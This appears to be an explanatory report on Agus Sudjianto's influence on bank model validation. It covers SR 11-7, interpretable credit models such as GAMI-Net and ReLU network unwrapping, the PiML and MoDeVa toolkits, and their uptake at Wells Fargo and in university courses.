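# Agus Sudjianto's influence on model validation practice and machine learning risk education

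## How banks validate models, and Sudjianto's part in it

Agus Sudjianto is an engineer who spent more than eleven years as head of model risk at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States. Large banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, catch fraud, value securities and work out how much capital to hold. Model risk is the risk of loss or harm from a model that is wrong or that someone uses wrongly, and model risk management is the rules, people and tests a bank uses to keep that risk within limits. With the statistician Aijun Zhang and others, Sudjianto also wrote papers and software for model risk management, including PiML, a free Python toolbox for building and testing machine learning models whose workings a person can follow.

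### A model that predicts default

Suppose someone applies for a credit card. The bank enters the applicant's income, debts, credit score and payment history into a formula that its staff fitted to the records of past borrowers. The formula calculates a probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The bank approves the card if that probability is low enough and declines the application otherwise.

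This is a model under the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into estimates. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that came with it.

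A model that predicts loan defaults can lose a bank money in two main ways. The model may be wrong, because someone coded a variable badly or because past borrowers do not resemble present applicants. Or the model may be sound, but the bank uses it for the wrong job. A model fitted to salaried customers with long credit records could do well for years and then do badly when the bank launches a student card. Misuse can also happen without anyone deciding to use the model differently, as customers and markets change. In each case the bank lends to people who will not repay and turns away people who would have. Sudjianto pointed out in a 2024 podcast interview, GDS Link's *Agus Sudjianto Discusses Democratizing AI, Interpretable Machine Learning, and Lessons from Crises*, that a wrong refusal can also alter the applicant's economic prospects.

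In the same interview he said the 2008 financial crisis taught the humbling lesson that models work in good times, when they are little needed, and fail in bad times, when the bank needs them to predict its losses. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen studied a case from the mortgage market whose result they call "a spectacular failure". A federal regulator set capital requirements for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with a stress test, a calculation of how a firm would fare in a severe downturn. While the rule was in force, the regulator never changed the specification or parameters of a key component, which predicted how 30-year fixed-rate mortgages would perform, and it assumed too mild a fall in house prices.

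US regulators had advised banks on model validation since at least May 2000, when the OCC issued a bulletin on it. By 2011 they wanted broader guidance that also covered how banks develop, use and govern models. Mark Levonian, a senior OCC official, said in the agency's news release that banks should handle model risk like any other risk, by finding its sources, measuring it and controlling it (OCC, 2011). In SR 11-7, issued in April 2011, the regulators cited experience "over the past several years" and the spread of models into more complex products. They also warned that estimates of risk can become too optimistic when the economy is doing well. That warning seems to allude to the 2008 crisis, though they did not name it.

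SR 11-7 was guidance, so it was written in terms of what banks "should" do. It remained in effect for fifteen years, until the agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

### Why developers do not mark their own work

In model validation, people independent of the developers check that a model is sound and fit for its intended use. Independence matters because the team that spent a year building a model to predict defaults wants to see it used, and so does the card business that asked for it. The Federal Reserve and OCC also point out that users seldom challenge a model whose errors work in their favour.

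Independence does not achieve much by itself. A validator may report that the default model understates losses among people with short credit histories, and the card business may still launch the model. So the regulators built SR 11-7 around what they called effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the skill, independence and standing to get a model changed or stopped. They wanted validators to report to someone with enough rank to get problems fixed, and to have explicit authority to challenge developers. They also wanted banks to reject models whose flaws were too severe to repair. Developers could still do some of the validation work, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically and made further checks.

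Wells Fargo's structure follows this pattern. The bank's *Quantitative Analytics Model Development Centers* lists nine units that build models, including one for the consumer business. A different group, Model Risk, handles validation. One of its teams validates and approves all of the bank's retail credit decision models, according to UNC Charlotte's *Harsh Singhal*, a profile of the team's head. A new default model for credit cards therefore needs the validators' approval. An organisation chart can't show whether they ever refuse it. The regulators suggested looking for actual instances in which validation had changed a model or its use.

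### From engines to model risk

Sudjianto worked at Ford from the early 1990s, first on quality and reliability and then on the design of V6 and V8 engines. He also earned a doctorate in engineering at Wayne State University, studying machine learning at a time when, he told GDS Link, nobody was hiring for it. Around the start of 2004 Bank of America recruited him to improve its processes, though he told the recruiters he knew nothing about banking. He later headed quantitative risk there, then moved to Lloyds Banking Group in Britain as director of modelling and analytics and chief model risk officer. He then joined Wells Fargo, where he stayed until he retired in spring 2024, according to Process Excellence Network's *Agus Sudjianto*.

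Within months of retiring, he joined H2O.ai, a software company, as a senior vice president. In July 2024 the University of North Carolina at Charlotte made him an executive in residence (*SDS Welcomes Agus Sudjianto as the new Executive in Residence*), and he began to co-teach a course there.

These jobs gave him very different amounts of power over how banks validate models. At Bank of America he managed groups that developed quantitative methods, which is closer to building models than to checking them. At Lloyds he had formal responsibility for model risk. He had the most power at Wells Fargo. Wells Fargo's *Agus Sudjianto* (2018) describes him as responsible for model risk management across the company and as chair of its Model Risk Committee, and he reported to the chief risk officer. A person in that position can shape what validators test and back them when a business unit objects.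 He had no authority over other banks, though.

Sudjianto can offer testing tools through H2O.ai and recommend methods at UNC Charlotte, but neither role lets him delay the launch of a model at a bank. His job at H2O.ai, according to *H2O.ai Taps Agus Sudjianto to Make GenAI Trustworthy*, is to develop products that evaluate generative AI. His team at Wells Fargo had used the company's software for years.

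Sudjianto also brought an approach to testing from Ford. An engine has to start in a Minnesota winter and run in Death Valley in summer, so engineers test it until it breaks. He likewise regards a model as a product that will eventually fail, and he wants validators to find out where, how badly and why. Everything he has published on validation takes this approach.

Sudjianto's slides *Quantitative risk management and stress test to ensure safety and soundness* (2017), from his Wells Fargo years, are an early public record of what this meant in practice for the models that banks use in stress tests. Validators were to rerun or recode a model independently and check how it performed when they fitted it without data from the crisis years. They were also to build rival models, which Sudjianto expected to be more complicated than the bank's working model and probably better, since nobody had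 to maintain them or run them every day. This standard was more demanding than that of the regulators, who had asked for comparison with alternative models but had not asked validators to outdo the developers.

### The default model goes through validation

After he left the bank, Sudjianto wrote up the practice at length with Zhang. Zhang heads machine learning and validation engineering in Wells Fargo's model risk group and was previously a statistics professor in Hong Kong, according to UNC Charlotte's *Aijun Zhang*. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) divides validation into conceptual soundness, outcome analysis and ongoing monitoring, the same three "core elements" that regulators had named in 2011.

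A model is conceptually sound if its design, data and assumptions make sense for its purpose. For the default model, a validator first checks whether incomes are missing and for whom, whether any credit scores are impossible, such as negative ones, and whether a very high income is a typing error or belongs to a rich customer. The validator then examines the inputs. Sudjianto and Zhang prefer inputs with a plain meaning, such as the ratio of debt to income, and relationships that run in one direction, so that more income never counts against an applicant. Next, the validator compares the model with simpler and more complex alternatives to see whether its complexity makes it more accurate, and refits it on different samples and with different random starting points to see whether the result was a fluke.

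In 2011, regulators already expected banks to assess data, justify their choice of variables and compare alternatives, and much of this adds detail to those expectations. Sudjianto and Zhang also take a strong position on machine learning, which SR 11-7 does not mention. They favour inherently interpretable models, whose own structure shows how each input affects the output. They distrust post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training, because they are approximations and may misdescribe the model. Lenders also have a legal reason to care, because a 2022 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau circular, which Sudjianto and Zhang cite, told creditors that they must give specific reasons for refusing an applicant, however complex the algorithm.

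At this stage, they suggest finding causes of default by testing whether an input still predicts default once the validator has accounted for the other inputs. This advice needs more caution than they give it, because an input can pass that test without causing default if it stands in for something the bank never recorded.

Outcome analysis compares the model's outputs with actual results, both overall and in parts of the data. The regulators' main example was back-testing, in which the bank compares forecasts with results from a period that the developers did not use. Sudjianto and Zhang focused mostly on how models perform in parts of the data. The default model may look accurate on average and do well for credit scores between 600 and 750, yet fail below 500 or above 800. It may also make more errors for minority applicants, which would raise a question of fairness. When validators find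 a weak region, they look for the cause. The model might be too simple for those borrowers, or it might be fitted too closely to quirks in a small group.

They then ask how far the bank can rely on a single prediction, and recommend conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to produce ranges that contain the true value at a chosen rate. They also ask whether a trivial change in recorded income would reverse the decision, and how well the model would perform if the mix of applicants shifted, say towards lower incomes in a recession. The regulators had already wanted banks to find the conditions in which a model becomes unreliable, and had recommended both sensitivity analysis and ranges around estimates. The methods for doing this in machine learning models are much newer.

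Ongoing monitoring starts when the bank begins using the default model. If the model is making more mistakes after a year, the applicants may have changed while the link between their circumstances and default stayed the same, which statisticians call data drift. Or the link itself may have changed, so that a given income and credit score now imply a different chance of default. This is called concept drift, and it is more serious because the relationship the model learned no longer holds.

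Sudjianto and Zhang propose a way to tell a change in the mix of borrowers from a change in the relationship the model learned. For each new borrower, the validator finds the most similar borrowers in the model's development data, then compares the model's errors in the two groups. If the errors are similar, the model still works for those kinds of borrowers, and the bank is seeing a different mix of them. If the errors differ, the relationship has changed. The procedure is sensible and goes well beyond anything in SR 11-7, but it depends on finding old borrowers who resemble the new ones, and in a severe shock there may be none. Sudjianto gave GDS Link the example of the pandemic, when unemployment reached levels absent from the models' development data.

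In their paper, Sudjianto and Zhang list continuous learning, in which a model keeps updating itself on new data, as one remedy for drift, although they warn that such models need careful watching. In the interview that same year, Sudjianto called continuous learning "completely wrong" for models that approve loans. He argued that a bank may still hold a loan in the next recession, so the model has to be right about bad times from the start. For the default model, his advice in the interview is better than the paper's suggestion of continuous learning.

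### What kind of evidence this is

Sudjianto and Zhang base their account on experience of running model risk management since SR 11-7 came out, which few people could match. But they are practitioners describing their own field, and they recommend PiML, which they helped to create. The default examples are hypothetical. They report no real case in which validation caught a flawed model, no losses avoided and no figures on how many banks use any given test. They also mix descriptions of what banks typically do with proposals for what banks ought to do, and a reader cannot always tell which is which.

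A useful test would compare how often models failed, for instance during the pandemic, at banks that validated this way and at banks that did not. That study would be hard to run, because the same guidance covered all the large US banks and banks have little reason to publish their failures. Without this kind of evidence, the claim that these practices reduce losses remains a reasonable professional judgement.

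Sudjianto and Zhang also get some details wrong. They write that SR 11-7 requires banks to report validation results to regulators periodically, but it contains no such requirement. The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted senior management to report on model risk to the bank's own board, and documentation good enough for supervisors and others to use. Sudjianto and Zhang also treat the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ, as another name for the population stability index, a drift score familiar in credit risk. The two have different formulas and scales, so an alarm threshold set for one would be wrong for the other.

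A larger gap is the paper's brief treatment of effective challenge. The regulators wrote pages about authority, incentives, pay and rank, but Sudjianto and Zhang give independence only a few lines in their introduction before turning to testing. A bank could run every test in the paper even if nobody acted on its validators' findings. The paper also doesn't discuss overrides, where a loan officer ignores the model, or the special difficulty of validating a model bought from a vendor.

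Regulators therefore deserve most of the credit for the basic design of validation, and banks deserve some for their work before SR 11-7, since the regulators described many of its activities as "common industry practice". The 2011 text already included independent review, the three parts of validation, back-testing, sensitivity analysis, benchmarking and a review of every model at least once a year. Sudjianto's team contributed methods for a kind of model that the text had not addressed. There is some outside evidence that Wells Fargo used such methods. The trade publication Risk.net reported, in *Wells touts new explainability technique for AI credit models*, that researchers at the bank had begun deploying their own technique for explaining neural networks, in the hope of using more complex models in credit decisions. No regulator had asked for that technique, and Sudjianto had the authority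 to get it used at the bank.

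## The PiML toolbox: interpretable models and tests for weakness

A bank that turns down a credit card applicant has to give reasons. With a logistic regression, the traditional formula for lending, staff can read the reasons off the coefficients. Many machine learning models are black boxes, made up of hundreds of decision trees or thousands of neural network weights that nobody can read as reasons.

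Some banks keep their black-box models and explain the predictions afterward. LIME, for example, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs for inputs similar to a single applicant's. SHAP divides the difference between that applicant's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. PiML grew out of Sudjianto's preference for models that people can understand without such explanations.

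### The case against explaining black boxes

Sudjianto and Zhang (2021), in *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models*, object that LIME and SHAP are approximations and can be fooled. They cite Slack and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that a developer can hide a model's bias from both methods. A lender could then turn people down because of their race and still produce innocent-looking explanations. Sudjianto and Zhang also expect black boxes to be harder to defend to regulators. In 2021 the OCC told its examiners to check whether a bank considers explainability when rating its AI models.

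Sudjianto was blunter with GDS Link, calling post-hoc explainers "not reliable" and saying that interpretability was "solved" for tabular data (data in rows and columns). He has also argued for interpretable credit models alongside Scott Zoldi of the credit-scoring company FICO, in FinRegLab's podcast *Agus Sudjianto/Scott Zoldi*.

There is no agreed way to measure interpretability, so "solved" is too strong a word. Sudjianto and Zhang admit that the concept is loosely defined, and they propose rating models from one to four stars. A model earns stars if, for instance, it uses few inputs, adds up their effects and keeps those effects smooth. Logistic regression gets four stars and their own GAMI-Net gets three and a half. The ratings are Sudjianto and Zhang's judgement, partly of their own models, and they did not test whether validators or loan officers understood the models any better.

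### GAMI-Net

Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto (2020), in *GAMI-Net*, proposed a neural network that adds up effects simple enough to draw. For a model of default, the formula is:

log-odds of default = μ + Σ hⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. The baseline μ is the same for everyone. Each hⱼ is a curve for one input, such as income, and each fⱼₖ is a surface for a pair of inputs. A small neural network produces each curve and surface, and the sums include only the inputs and pairs that remain after training.

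In an invented example, a credit card applicant starts from a baseline of -3.0, which on its own would mean a default probability of about 5%. A high ratio of debt to income adds 1.2, and a recent missed payment adds 0.8. The pair term adds another 0.3, because in this model a missed payment is a worse sign in someone with heavy debts. The total is -3.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.3 = -0.7, which the bank converts to a probability with 1 / (1 + e^0.7), or about 33%. If the bank refuses the card, it can cite the debts and the missed payment, since those are the numbers that produced the prediction. The 0.3 is a little harder to attribute because it belongs to both inputs.

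A sum like this could easily become too long to read, because 20 inputs make 190 possible pairs. Yang and colleagues limit it with three constraints:

- Sparsity: they rank the effects by how much each one varies across the data, and drop those that add almost nothing to accuracy on held-out cases.
- Heredity: a pair can enter only if at least one of its inputs already has a curve of its own.
- Marginal clarity: they penalise any overlap between a pair's surface and the curves of its two inputs. Otherwise part of the effect of debt could move from the debt curve into the surface for debt and missed payments without changing a single prediction, and the bank could read two different stories off equally accurate models.

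They fit the curves first, then fit at most 20 pairs to the errors that remain, and finally retrain everything together.

Lou and colleagues had already published a model of this general form, with one-input and two-input effects, in 2013, and Microsoft's explainable boosting machine (EBM) fits such a model with decision trees. Yang and colleagues contributed the neural network version and its constraints. They argue that trees produce curves with sudden jumps that are hard to explain, such as large swings in the predictions for bank customers over 80.

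In 2020 they compared GAMI-Net with several black boxes, including XGBoost, a popular method that adds up many decision trees. One task was to predict which customers would open a term deposit, using 45,211 records from a bank's marketing campaign. They measured accuracy by AUC, which shows how well a model ranks cases, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. GAMI-Net scored 93.33 and XGBoost 93.01, which is a tie because GAMI-Net's own score varied by more than that from one run to the next. The most important input was the length of the last call to the customer, which a bank cannot know before making the call.

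GAMI-Net did clearly worse than XGBoost on 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals, with a typical error of 53.68 bikes against 42.33. It kept all 20 of the input pairs it was allowed, so the limit may have held it back, or demand may depend on three inputs at once. Results on 20 further datasets, none of them about loan defaults, were mixed. For example, GAMI-Net's error was about 10% lower than XGBoost's on abalone data and about 10% higher on Californian house prices. It did best on simulated data, but Yang and colleagues had built those data from one-input and two-input effects, the form GAMI-Net assumes.

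### Reading a neural network region by region

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) found a practical way to interpret deep ReLU networks exactly, although this common type of neural network looks much harder to interpret than GAMI-Net. *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* describes the method, which they implemented in a software package called Aletheia.

A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. So for any one applicant, each unit is either on or off. Applicants with the same pattern of on and off units belong to the same region. Within a region, the network reduces to one linear formula, because the units that are on only multiply and add.

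An invented network has two units and one input, a card balance of x thousand dollars. The first unit outputs x - 2 once the balance passes 2, and the second outputs x - 4 once it passes 4. The log-odds of default are -3, plus 0.5 times the first unit's output, plus 1.0 times the second's. Below 2, both units output 0 and the log-odds stay at -3. Between 2 and 4, the log-odds are -4 + 0.5x, and above 4 they are -8 + 1.5x. These three linear formulas give the same log-odds as the network for every balance.

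Mathematicians already knew that ReLU networks are made of linear pieces. Aletheia finds the pieces that contain training data and calculates the formula for each.

The number of pieces makes the network hard to interpret. One test used 9,871 records of home equity borrowers released by FICO, with 35 inputs. The network split about 7,900 training records into 7,423 regions, so nearly every borrower had their own formula. In 98.2% of the regions, there was either one borrower or several with the same outcome. A formula for one borrower may be exact, but a validator can learn almost nothing from it about how the model treats people in general.

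Sudjianto and colleagues therefore merge neighbouring regions that have similar formulas and fit a new linear model to each merged region. When they did this with the FICO data, only one region was left, which made the model a logistic regression. Over 100 repetitions, the merged models had an average AUC of 80.5, against 80.0 for the original networks, so the deep network was unnecessary for this dataset. Merging reduced accuracy on other datasets. On simulated points arranged in two circles, AUC fell from 91.7 to 87.2, and errors also rose for a simulated wave and for Boston house prices.

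Their main lending example used mortgage records that they had altered for confidentiality. They trained on a sample in which half the loans had defaulted, compared with about 1% in the full data. A small network produced 62 regions, which merging reduced to three. The largest held 85% of the loans, and credit score and loan size relative to the home's value mattered most there. In another, 90% of the loans defaulted, and the main factor was whether the borrower was already behind on payments, which a credit officer would find believable.

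The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Merging raised the AUC on test data from 83.16 to 83.88, but elsewhere the paper gives the original network's AUC as 84.29, which would make the change a loss. The paper does not test boosted trees such as XGBoost on the same data. It reports only that the network did about as well as the best models in an earlier paper.

Merging also produces a new model that only approximates the old one. A bank that wants exact explanations therefore has to use the merged model to make its decisions.

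### Can post-hoc explanations be trusted?

Sudjianto is right that post-hoc explanations can mislead, but he dismisses them too broadly. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested these explanations on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017, as part of a project by the nonprofit research group FinRegLab and Stanford's business school. Seven companies, including Sudjianto's later employer H2O.ai, applied their tools to the same lending models, which ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The researchers also tried open-source tools.

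Each tool had to identify the inputs behind an applicant's refusal. The researchers changed those inputs in the applicant's favour and checked whether the predicted risk fell further than when they changed random inputs or closely correlated ones. Some tools passed this test, even on complex models, but others did no better than a random choice. The good tools also largely agreed once the researchers grouped related inputs, such as mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late.

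So some post-hoc tools find inputs that matter to the model, and a bank can test whether its own tool is one of them. The researchers acknowledge the study's limits. They did not know which inputs mattered most in the models trained on real data, so they could compare tools with each other and with random choice, but could not show that any tool had found the most important inputs. They also did not evaluate inherently interpretable models, so their results can't show which approach is better.

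Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) take a middle position in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argue that researchers should test whether an explanation helps with a specific use, whether it comes from the model's design or from a later method. That seems right, and by this standard Sudjianto's side has done less of this testing than FinRegLab. The papers on GAMI-Net and Aletheia report accuracy and show charts, but they don't test whether people can use the charts to catch a bad model.

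The choice of model then depends largely on how much accuracy a bank loses by using an interpretable one. If an interpretable model predicts as well as a black box, the bank has little reason to take on the extra work of explaining a black box. The FICO result supports Sudjianto, since a logistic regression was enough. It is only one dataset, but it is about borrowers, so it makes his case more convincing for lending than for bike rentals.

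When two inputs are correlated, as income and credit limit often are, even a readable model can divide their effect between them in many ways and predict equally well. The bank might then tell an applicant that income was the problem when the explanation from another equally good model would have been the credit limit. GAMI-Net's marginal clarity penalty does not fix this, because it separates a pair's surface from the curves of its inputs but does not separate those curves from each other. Blattner and colleagues give a similar warning about post-hoc tools.

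Interactions are another difficulty. People can view the joint effect of two inputs as a surface, but Sudjianto and Zhang concede that effects of many inputs at once are hard to interpret "as we live in a 3D world". GAMI-Net leaves out these larger interactions, which the GAMI-Net paper suggests are usually rarer than pairs. Even so, its bike rental model used nine curves and 20 surfaces. Each is easy to read, but it is less clear that anyone can keep all 29 in mind.

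The methods also depend on individually meaningful inputs, such as income or a missed payment, rather than single pixels or fragments of words. Sudjianto told GDS Link that language and vision models were "completely different" and still a challenge.

### The tests in PiML

Sudjianto told GDS Link that he and four colleagues at Wells Fargo built PiML in about five months for a workshop at an industry conference. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists nine kinds of interpretable model in the toolbox, including GAMI-Net, ReLU networks and Microsoft's EBM. Users can click through menus or write Python code. The package also includes LIME and SHAP, although Sudjianto and his co-authors have doubts about them.

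PiML's tests need only a model's data and predictions, so a validator can run them on a black box. This makes them just as useful to someone who disagrees with Sudjianto about interpretability.

To find groups for which a model performs badly, PiML's weak-spot test divides the data into slices by one or two inputs, measures the error in each slice and flags the worst. Suppose a model that predicts loan defaults makes 800 errors in 10,000 cases, a rate of 8%. That overall rate could hide a slice of 500 people with short credit histories for whom the model makes 100 errors, a rate of 20%. The rate for everyone else would be 700 in 9,500, or about 7.4%.

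Chance can't plausibly explain 100 errors where the validator would expect 40, but it can more easily explain a high error rate in a small slice. Five errors among 25 people is also a 20% error rate, and with a true rate of 8%, about one slice in 20 of that size would have at least that many errors by luck. A validator who searches hundreds of slices will find some of these, and should check them on fresh data before asking anyone to rebuild the model.

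The overfitting test uses the same slices but compares errors on the training data with errors on data the model has not seen. If the model is wrong on 3% of the training cases in a slice and 20% of the new ones, it has probably memorised quirks of the training cases. If both rates are high, the model may be too simple for that group.

PiML uses split conformal prediction to assess reliability. For example, a model might predict how many dollars a bank will lose on a loan. The validator sets aside 999 cases not used in training and sorts the model's errors on them from smallest to largest. To get ranges that should contain the true loss 90% of the time, the validator takes the 900th error. If that error is $400, a prediction of $2,000 becomes a range from $1,600 to $2,400. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the method gives a set of possible answers, and a set containing both means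 the prediction is too uncertain to choose between them.

The ranges are right 90% of the time only on average, and only if new borrowers resemble the 999. They could be right 95% of the time for most borrowers and 70% for a small group. PiML combines the method with slicing, which helps a validator find the borrowers whose predictions are least certain.

The robustness test adds small random changes to the inputs, measures the model's performance again and repeats this with larger changes. If AUC drops sharply after tiny changes to recorded income, the model is relying on income differences too small to be reliable. The resilience test measures how far performance falls when the mix of cases shifts. A validator who builds the shifted data from old records can learn how the model performs when there are more of the borrowers it predicted poorly, though not how it would perform in a new shock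 like the pandemic.

PiML also tests overall accuracy and fairness. The validator and the bank still have to decide how large a weakness is acceptable. The PiML paper reports no trial of whether these tests catch faults that validators would otherwise miss, and it acknowledges earlier tools for finding weak slices. PiML combined such tests with interpretable models in a single free package.

### From PiML to MoDeVa

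PiML's page on the Python Package Index, *An integrated Python toolbox for interpretable machine learning*, lists the early release dates. Version 0.1.0 came out on 4 May 2022 with the menus. Version 0.2.0 added the Python functions in June, 0.3.0 added classic statistical models in July, and 0.4.0 added more models and tests on 31 October. Version 0.5 followed in May 2023. From version 0.6, validators could test a model using only its predictions, which is useful when a vendor will not hand over the model.

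The index still lists a version of 0.6 as the current release. It runs only on Python 3.7 to 3.10, and Python's developers had scheduled security fixes for 3.10 to end in October 2026. Banks usually have to run supported software, so PiML is becoming harder for them to use.

Sudjianto's later toolkit, MoDeVa, runs on Python 3.12 and, much like PiML, trains interpretable and black-box models, explains them, tests them for weaknesses and compares them. Version 2.1.0 dates from July 2026. The main change is that MoDeVa is proprietary, with a free tier for developers and enterprise tiers for the full set of features, whereas PiML is free for anyone. Having paying customers may make MoDeVa more likely to stay up to date than PiML was. But students and small banks lose free access to some of the tools, and validators may find it harder to check the software itself.

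## Use in university courses and bank validation teams

On 30 March 2025, Sudjianto recommended that PiML's users switch to its successor, MoDeVa. He looked back on "three impactful years" in a notice at the top of SelfExplainML's *PiML-Toolbox* (2022), the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub. PiML's impact over that period is hard to establish because banks seldom say what software their validators use. The best evidence comes from Wells Fargo, where Sudjianto was in a position to get his own methods used.

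### Wells Fargo

The Risk.net article *Wells touts new explainability technique for AI credit models* is about ReLU networks, so the technique that Wells Fargo had begun deploying is almost certainly the one behind Aletheia. The article is good evidence that the method got beyond a research paper, but weaker evidence that it was used in lending. The bank was still only hoping to use more complex models for credit decisions, so a ReLU network may never have approved or refused a loan there. The word "touts" also suggests that the news came from the bank itself.

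The evidence for PiML's use at the bank is Sudjianto's own statement to GDS Link that both model developers and validators used it widely. He managed the validators, so he was well placed to know. But staff have an obvious reason to use a tool that the head of their department helped write, so its wide use is weak evidence that PiML was better than the alternatives.

Aijun Zhang, one of Sudjianto's co-authors, completed a doctorate on credit risk modelling at the University of Michigan in 2009. Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Zhang Aijun* lists the statistician Vijay Nair and Sudjianto as his advisers. Zhang then became a professor at the University of Hong Kong, where he supervised the doctorate that another co-author, Zebin Yang, finished in 2021. Yang was the first author of the GAMI-Net paper in 2020, so Yang and Zhang probably did much of that work in Hong Kong. Zhang later joined the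 model risk group that Sudjianto ran. In this case, a bank got a method from a university through people who already knew each other.

Sudjianto told GDS Link that he built PiML with four colleagues, three developers and a leader, and that he wrote code too. The paper by Sudjianto and colleagues also has five authors, so the developers were probably Yang, Yu Su and Ningzhou Zeng, with Zhang as leader. GDS Link's biographical note calls Sudjianto "the creator of PiML", which gives the other four too little credit.

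Nair's documented contribution is to the research behind the toolbox. Nair wrote a 2023 paper with Hu, Sudjianto, Zhang and Jie Chen that compares ways to fit models of the same general type as GAMI-Net. Chen's job matters more for validation practice. The conference Machine Learning Week introduced Chen as head of decision science and AI model validation at Wells Fargo, with a team that covers fair lending, fraud, financial crime and marketing models. So at least one of these researchers has been in charge of validating models that the bank uses on its customers.

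Zhang stayed at the bank when Sudjianto retired and still heads validation engineering there, according to UNC Charlotte. This makes it less likely that the approach left the bank with Sudjianto, though we can't infer from a job title which tests the engineers run.

### Other banks

The evidence that other banks use the tools comes from people with a stake in them. Sudjianto and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "multiple financial institutions" had adopted PiML, but named none. They also thanked model risk staff at various institutions for their feedback, so people outside Wells Fargo had probably at least tried it. Sudjianto told GDS Link that his team ran four or five workshops a year and taught other banks, and that the industry used PiML widely.

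"Adopted" here could mean that a validator only tried PiML on sample data at a workshop, or that a validator uses it to explore a model before running the bank's official tests. The strongest meaning would be that the bank requires PiML's tests before it approves a model, but none of these statements includes that claim.

Even PiML's developers may not know how widely it is used. Anyone can download it without registering, so they would hear mainly from users who chose to write to them. Some banks could rely on it heavily without anyone outside noticing, so the lack of named users is only weak evidence that there are few. If another bank asked for PiML experience in a job advertisement, or one of its validators gave a talk about a fault they found with PiML, that would be stronger evidence of use than any general statement from the developers.

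Solytics Partners, a software vendor, markets the newer tool, MoDeVa, to data scientists, risk analysts and validation teams in finance, insurance and healthcare. This marketing is not evidence that validation teams have bought it.

### The course at George Washington University

The best evidence that Sudjianto's work is used in teaching comes from George Washington University, where he has no post. Patrick Hall teaches business analytics and responsible AI at its business school. *Introduction to Responsible Machine Learning* lists 17 software tools for the first lecture of Hall's course, including PiML and Microsoft's InterpretML, and gives students a worked PiML example for the first assignment. Three of the first lecture's 13 additional readings are papers by Sudjianto and his co-authors: the one on designing interpretable models, the GAMI-Net paper and the ReLU network paper. The readings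 for a later lecture on debugging include PiML's guide to its diagnostic tests.

Preparing an example takes more effort than adding a link to a list, so Hall must have thought PiML was useful for teaching. Students probably had a choice of tools, though, because the same lecture has a worked example for Microsoft's explainable boosting machine. The course materials don't record how many students ran the PiML code, or whether any used it again in a job.

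Hall also has a mild connection to Sudjianto. The course assigns chapters from Hall's book *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications*, and the Japanese edition, *高リスク分野のための機械学習* (Hall, Curtis and colleagues, 2025), includes a recommendation from Sudjianto as head of model risk at Wells Fargo. Experts often endorse each other's books, and the endorsement gives Hall no stake in PiML. But Hall already worked in Sudjianto's field. Hall's *Curriculum vitae* lists a consultancy that audits machine learning systems in consumer finance and trains company staff in model validation. The course is therefore poor evidence that PiML reached teachers outside the field. A course by someone with no connection to PiML's authors would be better evidence.

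### The course and workshop at UNC Charlotte

UNC Charlotte lists Sudjianto as co-teacher of DSBA 6010, a course on model risk management, and as an adviser to its TAIMing AI centre, which promotes model risk management as a way to make AI trustworthy. He told GDS Link that he wanted students to learn the discipline before they started work, and to take it into fields such as medicine that had no equivalent.

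The syllabus for UNC Charlotte's *DSBA 6010* (2024) overlaps with PiML. Students spend one week on post-hoc explanation, the next on inherently interpretable models, and the week after that on finding where a model is weak. The course description includes robustness, reliability, resilience and fairness, which are all names of PiML tests. However, the syllabus mentions neither PiML nor MoDeVa. Students may start with any software but must be able to write everything in Python by the end.

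UNC Charlotte's *6010 Special Topics in Data Science* (2025) keeps most of these topics and adds more on how institutions control risk. The first class covers past model failures and the rules of American, European and international regulators. It also introduces the "three lines of defense", in which the business, a separate risk function and internal auditors each help control risk. Monitoring and fairness get a week each. The course offers a broader education than PiML could, and it partly covers the questions of authority that Sudjianto and Zhang mostly left out of their paper on validation.

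The 2025 syllabus names only one instructor, Robert Fox, so it is unclear how much Sudjianto still teaches. Fox could have learned from his own career that banks care about explanations. According to UNC Charlotte's *Robert Fox*, he spent more than 20 years in industry, mostly in financial services, and headed data science at Bank of America Merchant Services. In *Learning by Doing*, he told Minor that interpretability was critical for credit decisions and that basic machine learning courses often overlooked explainability. The course is therefore solid evidence that the university teaches bank-style validation and that Sudjianto was involved, but much weaker evidence that students learn his tools.

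Sudjianto was the lead instructor of UNC Charlotte's two-day workshop on 7 and 8 July 2025, which used his tools. The university's *Mastering Modern AI Course* describes the workshop as "facilitated by MoDeVa". Participants spent the first day building and testing interpretable models, including GAMI-Net and ReLU networks, and the second on fairness and the validation of language models. A place cost $1,500, or $750 for employees of companies that had bought the TAIMing AI centre's top membership for $150,000. These prices suggest that the university was aiming more at employers than at students.

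Sudjianto had a commercial interest in what the workshop participants did afterwards. The workshop featured boosted trees, mixtures of experts and neural trees, the same types of model he had advertised as MoDeVa's attractions three months earlier. Companies pay for the full version of MoDeVa, so every validator who learned to use it was a possible customer. The inventor of a method is often the best person to explain it, and the workshop covered ideas that apply well beyond one product. But a bank deciding whether to pay for MoDeVa needs someone other than its creator to compare it with free software.

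The workshop is good evidence that Sudjianto was teaching MoDeVa to professionals. The advertised price shows what the university hoped companies would pay, but not how many did.

### Stars and downloads

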